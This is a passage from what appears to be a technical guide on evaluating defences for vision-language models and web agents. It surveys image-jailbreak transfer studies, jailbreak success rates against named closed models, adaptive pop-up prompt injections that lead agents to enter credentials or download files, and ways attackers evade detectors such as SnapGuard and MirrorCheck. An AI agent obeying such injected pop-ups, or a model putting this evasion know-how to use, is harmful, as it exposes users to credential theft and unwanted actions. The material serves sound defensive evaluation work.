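Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known negative result for VLMs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They studied more than 40 open VLMs. The attacker had full access to the source model, could change every pixel, and wanted a single image that would make the VLM comply with many different harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. The baseline was the same image before optimisation.

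The researchers attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 optimisation steps on the VLM it was optimised on, but had little or no effect on any other. This was true even when the two VLMs shared an image encoder or language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. The researchers then optimised images on groups of eight VLMs at once. Each image worked on all eight VLMs in its group but on none outside it.

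All 30 VLMs were therefore easy to jailbreak directly, but an evaluator who tested any one of them only with images made on the others would have judged it almost perfectly robust.

Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between near-copies of a model. When the target differed from the source only in having extra training data, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. Further training on the same data gradually weakened the attack. After three passes instead of one, the target scored about 40%, not far above the 30% baseline. The attack images did not transfer at all to a VLM whose developers had trained its adapter in a separate first stage.

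Attacking eight near-copies together brought the score close to the maximum on every target except the one with two-stage training. This matters to an operator whose product is a lightly fine-tuned public VLM, because an attacker can download the public version and make near-copies of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether transferable image attacks exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and the VLMs they studied are now old. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reported the same lack of transfer between VLMs of a different design, which process image and text tokens in a single network from the start.

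### Attacks on data and attacks on representations

These failures were surprising because perturbed images often transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. To explain the failures, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attack on the input data can transfer, but an attack on a model's internal representation of the data usually can't unless the two models represent the data in nearly the same way.

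They begin with a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ dimensions and multiplies it by a vector of weights $w$:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network uses different internal coordinates. Its representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two differences cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an attack that changes $x$ does the same harm to both.

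Now suppose that the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the representation instead. The output of the first network changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and that of the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For a change of limited size, the most harmful $\delta$ for the first network points in the direction of $w$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, the harm to the second network as a fraction of the harm to the first is

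$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so $R$ is usually tiny. Its average size is about

$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, as in the version of LLaVA described earlier, this comes to about 0.012. The attack would keep around 1% of its strength, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way.

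Experiments with classifiers fit this argument. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of one network that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels worked almost as well on new copies as on the copies used to make them, while attacks on the inner layers mostly failed to transfer. Attacks on language models' embeddings rarely transferred between independently developed models but consistently transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

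The argument needs an extra step for VLMs, because an image's pixels are also input data. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for the language model inside a VLM, which receives an image only as embeddings from an adapter. They compared these embeddings for 100 test images and found no two VLMs with similar ones. When they optimised the embeddings directly, bypassing the encoder and the adapter, the attacks did transfer. An attacker who can only upload images can't do this, but the result suggests that the adapter blocks transfer.

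The study's best-known experiment tested 16 VLMs that share a common design. An attacker with full access to two of them added text to a harmful request, and the researchers then tried the same text on the other 14. Success rates on these targets ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single attack. Attacks seemed to transfer better when the target used the same language model as the source models, and sharing an image encoder made little difference.

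But this experiment used no images, so it can't show whether a shared encoder helps an image attack transfer. It also doesn't compare text and image attacks directly, because the image results come from the earlier studies. Results varied widely between targets, so an evaluator who tested a single target could have picked one where the attacks rarely worked and concluded that text attacks don't transfer either.

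Gupta and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, their attacks on embeddings gave unstable results, and they studied only VLMs with adapters. They also have no proven measure for predicting whether an attack will transfer. One of the two measures they used gave some unrelated language models a similarity of 0.99, about the same as for fine-tuned copies.

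Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another explanation: an image can be changed in so many ways that the search finds a change that works only on the source model. This would account for how quickly they could attack eight VLMs at once. However, an attacker can also change a classifier's input image in an enormous number of ways, and attacks on classifiers do transfer, so the number of possible changes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

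### Shared image encoders

Many VLMs share a CLIP encoder, so a perturbation that disrupts the encoder could work on several of them, even if their language models differ.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) provide evidence in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that most of the damage does occur there. They built versions of LLaVA with the same type of language model but different encoders. The attacker had full access to the VLM, could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and tried to make the VLM's captions or answers wrong. The captioning score measures agreement with captions written by people, so higher is better.

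| Encoder | Captions, clean images | Captions, attacked images | Correct answers, clean images | Correct answers, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
| FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained on attacked images from the web with their text | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |

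Replacing the encoder made a large difference. Training the rest of the VLM on attacked images while keeping the standard encoder did not help, and both scores under attack were zero. Adding random noise to attacked images also brought their encoder and adapter features closer to those of the clean images, and the VLM's performance recovered substantially.

These attacks were not transfer attacks, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about transfer. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It found that attacks aimed at a specific answer transferred much better between VLMs with similar encoders, and it recommends against comparing success rates for such attacks across different architectures.

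Schaeffer and colleagues found no benefit from a shared encoder, which seems to contradict this. The attackers' goals may explain the difference. A perturbation can spoil a caption by corrupting the encoder's features in almost any way, but a jailbreak has to produce features that, after passing through a particular adapter, make the language model comply with a harmful request. Results for classifiers also show that a specific goal makes transfer harder. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one attack that aimed at a chosen wrong label always succeeded on ResNet-50 but only 5.0% of the time on VGG-16, where the best attack of the same type reached 54.2%.

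Different encoders can also attend to different parts of a picture, which *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) identifies as one reason perturbations transfer poorly between them.

### Attacks that work on closed models

More recent results show that some image attacks transfer. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) released 47,524 attacks made on six open VLMs. They also tested 1,100 attacks of each of five kinds on closed models, without access to those models' internals. BAP changes both the image and the text, and IDEATOR works over several turns of conversation. MML, FC Attack and CSDJ put harmful text inside the image. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced an answer an automated judge labelled harmful.

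| Target | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC Attack | CSDJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.91% | 30.45% | 76.03% | 61.00% | 78.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.09% | 37.82% | 84.64% | 71.36% | 83.16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.91% | 8.82% | 56.19% | 70.82% | 77.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.64% | 32.55% | 2.82% | 63.45% | 74.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.73% | 26.09% | 14.64% | 67.45% | 78.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.36% | 52.64% | 43.38% | 37.00% | 66.18% |

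This doesn't refute the earlier work, because Schaeffer and colleagues used precise pixel patterns, while most of the successful attacks here use text that any capable VLM can read. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, written words are probably closer to shared data than to a private representation, even when they appear in an image. PHANTOM did not test that explanation.

The choice of attack can change which model appears safer. Opus 4.7 is far safer than Opus 4.6 against MML but far less safe against BAP. The averages over the five attacks would hide both differences, since they are between 43% and 46% for all three Opus models. Success also depends on the type of request. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, MML succeeded with fewer than 1% of requests about privacy and 93% of those about intellectual property.

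Gallivanone and colleagues counted empty replies as failed attacks, and they think the providers' content filters caused most of these replies. The Opus models gave far more empty replies than the others. A low attack success rate in the table may therefore reflect a good filter, a cautious VLM or both, so anyone evaluating a detector should record blocks by the filter separately from refusals by the VLM.

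The figures probably overstate how well a typical attack transfers, because the researchers chose kinds of attack that had worked well in a trial and made more of them on source models whose attacks had transferred well. They also relied on a single automated judge and described the rates as relative indicators. The averages combine attacks from different source models, so they don't show which source would be best for a given target.

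### Choosing the source models

The studies point to different ways in which a source can resemble a target. A shared encoder should help attacks that corrupt visual features, and a shared language model seems to help text attacks. Some attacks also succeed on closed models whose components the attacker doesn't know. An evaluator who uses only one type of source could miss any of these routes, so the set of sources should include all of them:

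| What the source shares with the target | Attacker it represents | Attacks it tests best |
|---|---|---|
| The image encoder | Someone who knows or guesses which public encoder the product uses | Pixel perturbations, especially those meant to spoil an answer |
| The language model | Someone who knows which language model the VLM was built on | Text jailbreaks, alone or beside an image |
| Neither | Someone who knows nothing about the design | Written requests in images and other attacks that don't depend on one model |

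Using at least two sources in each group would keep one unusual model from deciding the result. The evaluator should use the same attack methods, requests and limits on every source, because a difference between methods could otherwise look like a difference between sources. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a public VLM, the set should also include that VLM and a few near-copies.

If attacks succeed only when the source shares the target's encoder, changing to a more robust encoder may help more than retraining the language model. If attacks from all three groups of sources succeed, keeping the design secret offers little protection. If every transfer attack fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the target is robust or the sources were poor. An operator with access to the target's parameters can find out by attacking it directly. Direct attacks succeeded on all 30 VLMs in Schaeffer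 and colleagues' study.

The choice of source models also depends on the detector's own components. NEARSIDE and HiddenDetect read the VLM's hidden states, so a perturbation that has no effect on the VLM will probably not trigger them. It might still disturb the separate image encoders in MirrorCheck, while a perturbation that does affect the VLM might not disturb those encoders. If a detector has a separate encoder, the evaluator should add source models that share it. An outsider who evaluates a closed product usually can't identify any of these components, and can only choose source models with as many different encoders and language models as possible.

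### Counting transfers

Researchers can report transfer in two ways, which can give very different rates for the same experiment. Conditional transfer is the share of attacks that succeed on the source model that also succeed on the target. Unconditional transfer is the share of all attempts that succeed on the target.

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 attempts. On the source, 400 succeed, and 80 of those 400 also succeed on the target. If none of the other 600 succeeds on the target, the rates are

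$$\text{conditional}=\frac{80}{400}=20\%\qquad\text{unconditional}=\frac{80}{1000}=8\%$$

Conditional transfer is better for judging how well attacks that work on the source model carry over to another model. Unconditional transfer also counts attempts that failed on the source model, so it shows what an attacker gains from all the attempts.

Evaluators often discard those failed attempts, but some may work on the target. If 30 of the 600 did, unconditional transfer would rise to 11%, while conditional transfer would stay at 20%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of the pictures but fooled the source model on only 49.2%, so at least 5.4% of the pictures fooled VGG-16 without fooling the source. It is better to try every attempt on the target when computing resources allow.

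Neither rate shows whether the attack caused the harmful answers, because the target might have given some of them anyway. The evaluator can check by sending the same 400 requests with the original images. If the target gives harmful answers to 60 of them, the attack raised the rate by only 5 percentage points, from 15% to the 20% conditional transfer rate.

Comparing the results request by request shows how many answers changed in each direction, while the totals show only the net difference. If 45 requests produced harmful answers with both versions of the image, 35 answers changed from harmless to harmful under attack and 15 changed from harmful to harmless. Randomness in the VLM's answers can cause changes in both directions, so repeating the clean-image run would show how many to expect without an attack.

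Published success rates don't always include this correction. Wang and colleagues count any misclassified attacked picture as a success. On VGG-16, I-FGSM had a success rate of 36.5% and the stronger MI-FGSM had 57.9%, but on a classifier trained to resist attacks, their rates were 39.7% and 40.6%. Much of that 40% is probably the defended classifier's ordinary error on clean pictures.

Finally, suppose the detector flags 50 of the 80 attacks that succeed on the target and misses the other 30. The table compares this case with a better source model, from which 320 of the 400 attacks transfer. It assumes that the detector catches the same share of successful attacks in both cases.

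| | Poor source | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful on the source | 400 | 400 |
| Also successful on the target | 80 | 320 |
| Successful on the target without an alarm | 30 | 120 |
| **Misses as a share of all attempts** | **3%** | **12%** |
| **Share of successful attacks flagged** | **62.5%** | **62.5%** |

With the poor source, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a miss rate of only 8%, so most of the apparent protection in a 3% miss rate comes from attacks that failed to transfer. Evaluators should therefore report how many attacks remain at each step, separately for each pair of source and target.

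### Comparing transfer results fairly

Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks did no better than older ones when tested under the same conditions. They trace unfair comparisons to several details of how the attacks are tested. Most of their advice also applies to detectors for VLMs.

They recommend comparing attacks within the same category, such as those that change how gradients are computed or those that use several sources at once. Methods from different categories can be combined, so comparing them as rivals may be misleading. Similarly, two detectors' scores are comparable only if the attacks came from the same sources.

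The version of each model matters. For example, a popular software library has updated its ResNet models with stronger training, which made them more robust. Wang and colleagues advise using the current parameters. Evaluators of closed VLMs should record the exact version and the test date, since a result for Opus 4.6 can be badly wrong for Opus 4.7.

Many studies test attacked pictures as arrays of decimal numbers, but a real attacker has to send an image file. Since compression can destroy a perturbation, evaluators should save each picture and test the saved file on both the source model and the target model. Otherwise they may blame poor transfer for damage that the file format caused.

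Wang and colleagues also want researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, because many recent attacks transfer better only by using far more of it per image. An operator can use that figure to judge which attackers have enough computing power to run the attack. The same considerations apply when an evaluator takes web pages made to mislead one agent and tests them on another.

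## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A transfer attack stays the same whether or not the detector catches it. A determined attacker whose first attempt fails will change the attack and try again, so an evaluator has to do the same. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds the condition that an adaptive attack must be made after the detector's design is final. If the developers later change the detector, they need a new attack.

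Defences that seemed to work when first tested have repeatedly failed against attacks designed to beat them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used tailored attacks to evade all ten detectors they studied, six of which had already done worse than expected against a generic attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past 13 defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences for language models and reached attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had found rates near zero.

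A fixed attack fails if it happens to leave the traces that the detector measures, but other attacks might succeed without leaving them. The response-profile detector, for example, had a lower AUROC against attacks designed to account for it.

### What a strong detection claim implies

Detecting perturbed images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection seems easier because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that any detector robust to changes up to a certain size can be used to build a classifier robust to changes half that size, though the classifier may be far too slow to use.

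In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The distance might be the largest change to any pixel. The requirement to label $x$ correctly rules out a detector that rejects everything.

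Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat x$, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat x$ and, if the detector gives a label, uses that label. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Such an image must exist, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find a different image $x'$, but $x'$ can't be far from $x$:

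$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

Within that distance, every label the detector gives is correct, so the classifier's answer is correct too. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is far too slow to be a practical way to build a neural network classifier, but it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and knows of no way to gain robustness from slow computation. A surprising claim about a detector's robustness therefore deserves as much suspicion as the matching claim about a classifier.

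For example, suppose developers claim that their detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. If they are right, it is possible to build a classifier, though a slow one, that is right 90% of the time when the limit is 4. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. Researchers would examine a claim of 90% for a classifier very closely, but they might accept the detector's result without much thought.

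To check a published detector, an evaluator can add up its errors at a single threshold:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ge 1-(\text{false-positive rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{error on clean images})$$

Tramèr worked out how good a classifier the reported results of 14 detectors would imply. For 12 of them, it was far better than any classifier known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy against perturbations of a size at which the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

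The check can also expose a weak adaptive test. One detector's developers used adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and reported a false-positive rate of at most 20%, a miss rate of at most 19%, and an error of 5% on clean images. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, but the best classifier reached only 10% at half the distance. Their test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that limit, an attacker could turn one digit into another, so no detector should have done well.

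Defences with mathematically proven robustness fit the theory closely. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at a limit of 4, and one detector had 37% at a limit of 8. Tramèr considers this weaker evidence because more computation can strengthen such proofs.

The theorem doesn't prove that any particular claim is false, since a developer may have made a real breakthrough. It applies only to classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and it requires a measure of distance that satisfies the inequality above. The usual measure of an image patch's size doesn't satisfy it. The theorem is therefore most useful for detectors of tampered pixels and can't be applied directly to pop-ups or written instructions. A paper that reports only an AUROC doesn't give enough information for the calculation.

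### Adaptive pop-ups against web agents

For pop-ups, the evaluator has to attack the detector directly, as Zhang and colleagues did in their AdaptiveVPI benchmark. It has 360 attack pages, 180 for computer-use agents and 180 for browser-use agents. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot and clicks on positions in it. A browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's interactive elements, such as buttons and input fields.

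Each set of 180 pages combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful actions. The pop-ups look like routine security checks, sign-in prompts or permission requests, and their wording doesn't mention the harmful action. The agents worked on local copies of the sites with invented credentials and harmless files.

The benchmark records three stages of an attack: *diversion*, when the agent reaches the attacker's page; *engagement*, when it interacts with that page; and *compromise*, when it takes the harmful action before any alarm. Downloads start directly from the pop-up and count only towards compromise, so the compromise rate can be higher than the engagement rate.

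In the fixed test, the researchers ran each page three times, for a total of 540 runs per combination of defence and agent type. In the adaptive test, a language model revised the wording of each pop-up and chose between a few backgrounds, using a description of the defence and feedback from earlier attempts. Each page was allowed ten attempts, including the original version. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times so that one lucky attempt could not decide the result.

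The tests covered three classes of defence. Detectors look for malicious content in the page. An action-level guard, DeAction, checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. Prompt-level defences give the agent warnings or examples but can't raise an alarm. The table gives compromise rates.

| Defence | Class | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
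|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| WARD-0.8B | Detector | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD-2B | Detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Embedding-I | Detector | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Embedding-T | Detector | 89.3% | 94.3% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| LLaVA prompt | Detector | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
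| DeAction | Action-level guard | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| VPI-Bench prompt | Prompt-level | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Pop-ups prompt | Prompt-level | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| WASP prompt | Prompt-level | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| In-Context Defense | Prompt-level | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

### Failures of coverage and failures under adaptation

The adaptive attacks compromised both types of agent about 92% of the time on average. But against the same defences, the fixed pages had already compromised browser-use agents 81% of the time and computer-use agents 78% of the time on average. Most of the defences did not cover this kind of attack, so the attacker could beat them without adapting.

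The two embedding classifiers and the LLaVA prompt, all from WAInjectBench, flagged none of the fixed pages. WARD, a guard model built for web agents, flagged very few. It had done much better on VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious instruction. There, SnapGuard, DeAction and both versions of WARD each reduced the compromise rate for browser-use agents from 35.1% to zero. An evaluator using only VPI-Bench would have thought the four defences equally good.

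A failure of coverage calls for different training data or access to different information, such as the address behind a button, while a failure under adaptation means that the defence responds to something the attacker can change. A higher compromise rate in the adaptive test isn't enough to tell which failure occurred, because a revised pop-up can also be more persuasive to the agent. Embedding-I had missed every fixed page, so the attacker had nothing to evade, yet compromise on browser-use agents still rose by 6.3 percentage points in the adaptive test.

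To separate these effects, the evaluator needs four results: the fixed and the adaptive attack, each with the defence on and off. AdaptiveVPI has no adaptive attack on an undefended agent. The detectors that raised no alarms on the fixed pages offer a rough substitute, with adaptive compromise rates averaging about 95% on browser-use agents and 96% on computer-use agents. Subtracting a defence's compromise rate from the undefended rate gives an estimate of its protection:

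| Defence and type of agent | Protection on fixed pages | Estimated protection under adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser-use | 73 points | 15 points |
| SnapGuard, computer-use | 68 points | 18 points |
| DeAction, browser-use | 19 points | 21 points |
| DeAction, computer-use | 31 points | 8 points |
| In-Context Defense, computer-use | 55 points | 27 points |

SnapGuard fails most clearly when the attacker adapts to it. It combines measurements of a screenshot's visual structure with a search for phrases that tell the reader to act. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages came from an image-complexity check that was triggered by plain areas of the page, so they had little to do with the pop-up's instruction. On computer-use agents, SnapGuard let 76.7% of the relevant runs reach the attacker's page but stopped all of them before the agent interacted with it. When the attacker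 adapted, agents interacted with the page in 83.3% of runs.

DeAction's protection on browser-use agents seems to have held up when the attacker adapted, perhaps because it judges the agent's action rather than the pop-up's wording. But it was still a poor defence, because it raised alarms on harmless pages in 43 of 60 runs with browser-use agents and 5 of 60 with computer-use agents. None of the other detectors raised an alarm in these runs, but the test used only 20 harmless pages for each type of agent, half of them clean and half with a cookie banner, and didn't include the plain layouts that had triggered SnapGuard.

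The three stages also help show which attack failures a defence caused. Without a defence, browser-use agents reached every attacker's page but didn't interact with it in 15.3% of runs, so those failures shouldn't be credited to a defence.

### Moving the attack to other agents

Zhang and colleagues also tested the revised pages, unchanged, on agents running on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. They used only pages that had compromised the original agent in at least two of three runs, which left between 133 and 180 of the 180 pages, depending on the defence.

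On these pages, the average compromise rate for browser-use agents was 84.1% with Gemma and 94.7% with Muse. For computer-use agents, it was 92.2% with Gemma and 83.9% with Muse. These conditional transfer rates leave out the pages that failed on the original agent. For example, with SnapGuard on Gemma's browser-use agent, 149 of the 180 pages qualified, and the compromise rate was 91.3%. Over all 180 pages, the rate would be between about 76%, if none of the other 31 worked, and about 93%, if all of them did.

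The test also kept the same defence and changed only the agent. A screenshot that SnapGuard has already accepted will probably pass again, so the experiment mainly tests whether another agent will follow the pop-up. SnapGuard made no difference to Gemma's compromise rate on the selected pages. To learn whether the evasion itself transfers, an evaluator would have to try pages adapted to one detector on another.

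### A retrained detector

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned WARD-2B on their attack pages. To measure false alarms, they kept the benchmark's pop-up pages but replaced the instructions with legitimate notices and removed the harmful actions. They also measured false alarms on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench.

| Measure | Type of agent | Original WARD-2B | Retrained WARD-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Browser-use | 87.0% | 0% |
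| Compromise | Computer-use | 91.5% | 0% |
| False alarms, AdaptiveVPI's harmless pop-ups | Browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms, AdaptiveVPI's harmless pop-ups | Computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms, VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups | Browser-use | 0% | 42.1% |
| False alarms, VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups | Computer-use | 0% | 45.6% |

The retrained detector stopped every attack, but it seems to have learned mostly to flag pop-ups. A test on pages without pop-ups might not have revealed this.

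The 0% compromise rate is also less impressive than it looks. In this comparison, the original detector's rates match its results on the fixed pages, not those under adaptation, so the retrained detector was apparently tested on the fixed pages too. The researchers say they trained it on "our attack pages" but don't say they held any back for the test. Because retraining produced a new detector, measuring its resistance to an adaptive attack would require a new attack adapted to it.

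### How far the AdaptiveVPI results go

The tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to run both types of agent, revise the pop-ups and replace the original model in DeAction. Without a defence, its agents fell for about nine in ten fixed pages. A more capable agent might ignore more of the pop-ups, but a more capable attacker might write better ones, so it is unclear which way the results would move. The tests on Gemma and Muse make it less likely that the weakness is specific to one model, although those tests used only selected pages.

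Replaying recorded runs up to the first alarm is reasonable for a detector that stops the agent. But the researchers did the same for DeAction, which normally gives the agent a reason for flagging an action so that the agent can try a different one. In a replay the agent can't do that, so the results may misrepresent both how well DeAction protects a user and how much its false alarms disrupt ordinary work.

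The attacker also received detailed feedback that a real operator might not reveal, including SnapGuard's measurements and DeAction's full responses. The definition of compromise is also broad, since typing any text into the attacker's sign-in page counts, even if it is not a password. But the attacker had only ten rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say that their rates are not upper limits on what an attacker could achieve.

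### Detectors that use randomness

Some developers try to stop adaptive attacks by making the detector unpredictable. Each time it checks an image, the random version of MirrorCheck chooses an image generator and a set of image encoders from a pool and adds fresh noise to the encoders' parameters. Fares and colleagues claim that this makes adaptive attacks by someone with full access "computationally intractable".

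In MirrorCheck's main adaptive test, the attacker had full access to the VLM and the detector, could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale, and had 100 optimisation steps. The attacker knew the pool of ten encoders but not which ones MirrorCheck would select. Detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and above 98% with seven or more. But the test used only ten pairs of images and target captions, which is very little evidence for a claim that adaptive attacks are intractable.

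A second test in the paper's appendix gives a different impression. Here the researchers varied how many of the detector's encoders the attacker knew. When the attacker knew all of them, accuracy was as follows:

| Encoders in the detector | Without added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

When the attacker knew the detector's only encoder, the detector did no better than guessing, with or without the noise, assuming the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images. When the attacker didn't know that encoder and had to use a different one instead, accuracy was 0.90. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from keeping the choice of encoders secret. Small differences between settings mean little, because every value in the table is a multiple of 0.05, which would fit a test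 on as few as 20 images.

Even a fixed attack could defeat a detector that used a single encoder. On the VLM UniDiffuser, MirrorCheck's accuracy against an ordinary transfer attack was 36.6% with one encoder and between 87% and 92% with each of the other four. The most likely explanation is that the attack had been optimised on the encoder with the lowest accuracy.

Fares and colleagues also measured how closely the VLM's captions matched the attacker's target. The average similarity was 0.73 for the ordinary attack but only 0.60 to 0.67 for the adaptive ones. They take this as a sign of robustness, since the attacker had to give up some of the intended effect to avoid detection. But the adaptive attacks could also have been poorly optimised. A longer search would help show which explanation is right.

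*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends first holding the defence's random choices fixed and checking that the attack works. If it fails, randomness can't be the reason, and the evaluator should suspect the attack. If it works, the evaluator should let the choices vary and have the attacker optimise for the average result. The threat model should state whether the attacker knows the pool of possible choices, the choices actually made, or neither.

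Randomness also gives an attacker a reason to send the same image again. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of missing a particular attacked image on each attempt. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

A detector without randomness gives the same verdict every time an attacker resends the same image. Evaluators can't tell from a 95% detection rate averaged over many images whether resending an image would work. The detector might miss each image 5% of the time, or it might always miss 5% of the images and always catch the rest. Evaluators can find out by testing each attacked image many times and reporting a detection rate for each one. If the operator blocks accounts after a few alarms, evaluators should assume the attacker can resend an image only until the account is blocked.

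In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defences that must withstand attackers with full access. They report that removing randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate and doesn't weaken a truly robust one. For MirrorCheck, this would mean testing a version with fixed components and no noise, and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

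### Recognising a weak adaptive test

An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is good or because the attack is bad. The simplest check is to compare it with the fixed attack. An adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attack, so adapting should never lower the success rate. AdaptiveVPI passes this check, since compromise rates rose for all 21 combinations of defence and agent type. If a paper reports a lower success rate for its adaptive attack than for the fixed one, the search for a stronger attack probably failed.

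Evaluators should also compare the fixed and adaptive attacks input by input. Suppose that out of 100 attacked images, the fixed attack gets 12 past the detector and the adaptive attack gets 30, but five of the 12 are not among the 30. An attacker who tries both will succeed on 35 images, so the evaluation should report a success rate of 35%. The five extra images are also evidence that the adaptive search missed attacks available to it.

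A small attack budget is another warning sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises plotting attack success against the number of optimisation steps and checking that doubling the steps doesn't raise it. If success is still rising when the test ends, the result mostly reflects how long the attack ran. The same check applies to rounds of feedback. For example, an evaluator could repeat AdaptiveVPI with 20 rounds against SnapGuard and see whether the compromise rate stays near 80%.

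For perturbations, the evaluator can also raise the limit on pixel changes until the attacker can replace the whole picture. The attack should then succeed 100% of the time. In MirrorCheck's case, an attacker who wants the VLM to describe a fire engine could submit a photograph of one. The description would match the picture, so the detector would have no mismatch to detect. If the adaptive attack still fails without a limit, the attack or the scoring must be faulty. This check doesn't suit a guard model that looks for harmful content, because such content breaks the policy however much the attacker changes the pixels.

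Attacks that use gradients should do better than random noise, transfer attacks and attacks that see only the detector's output. If they don't, the gradients are probably misleading. This is a particular risk with MirrorCheck, because gradients can't be calculated directly through the VLM's written description. Fares and colleagues trained a separate network to approximate this step and checked it by looking at the pictures it helped to generate. The pictures resembled the originals, but that doesn't establish that the gradients pointed the attack in a useful direction.

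When it is unclear why an attack failed, the evaluator can run the same attack on a detector already known to be weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new detector is not evidence of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a useless defence could pass every check on its list, so developers who complete the list should still publish their code and model for others to attack.

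## Setting the alarm threshold for real traffic

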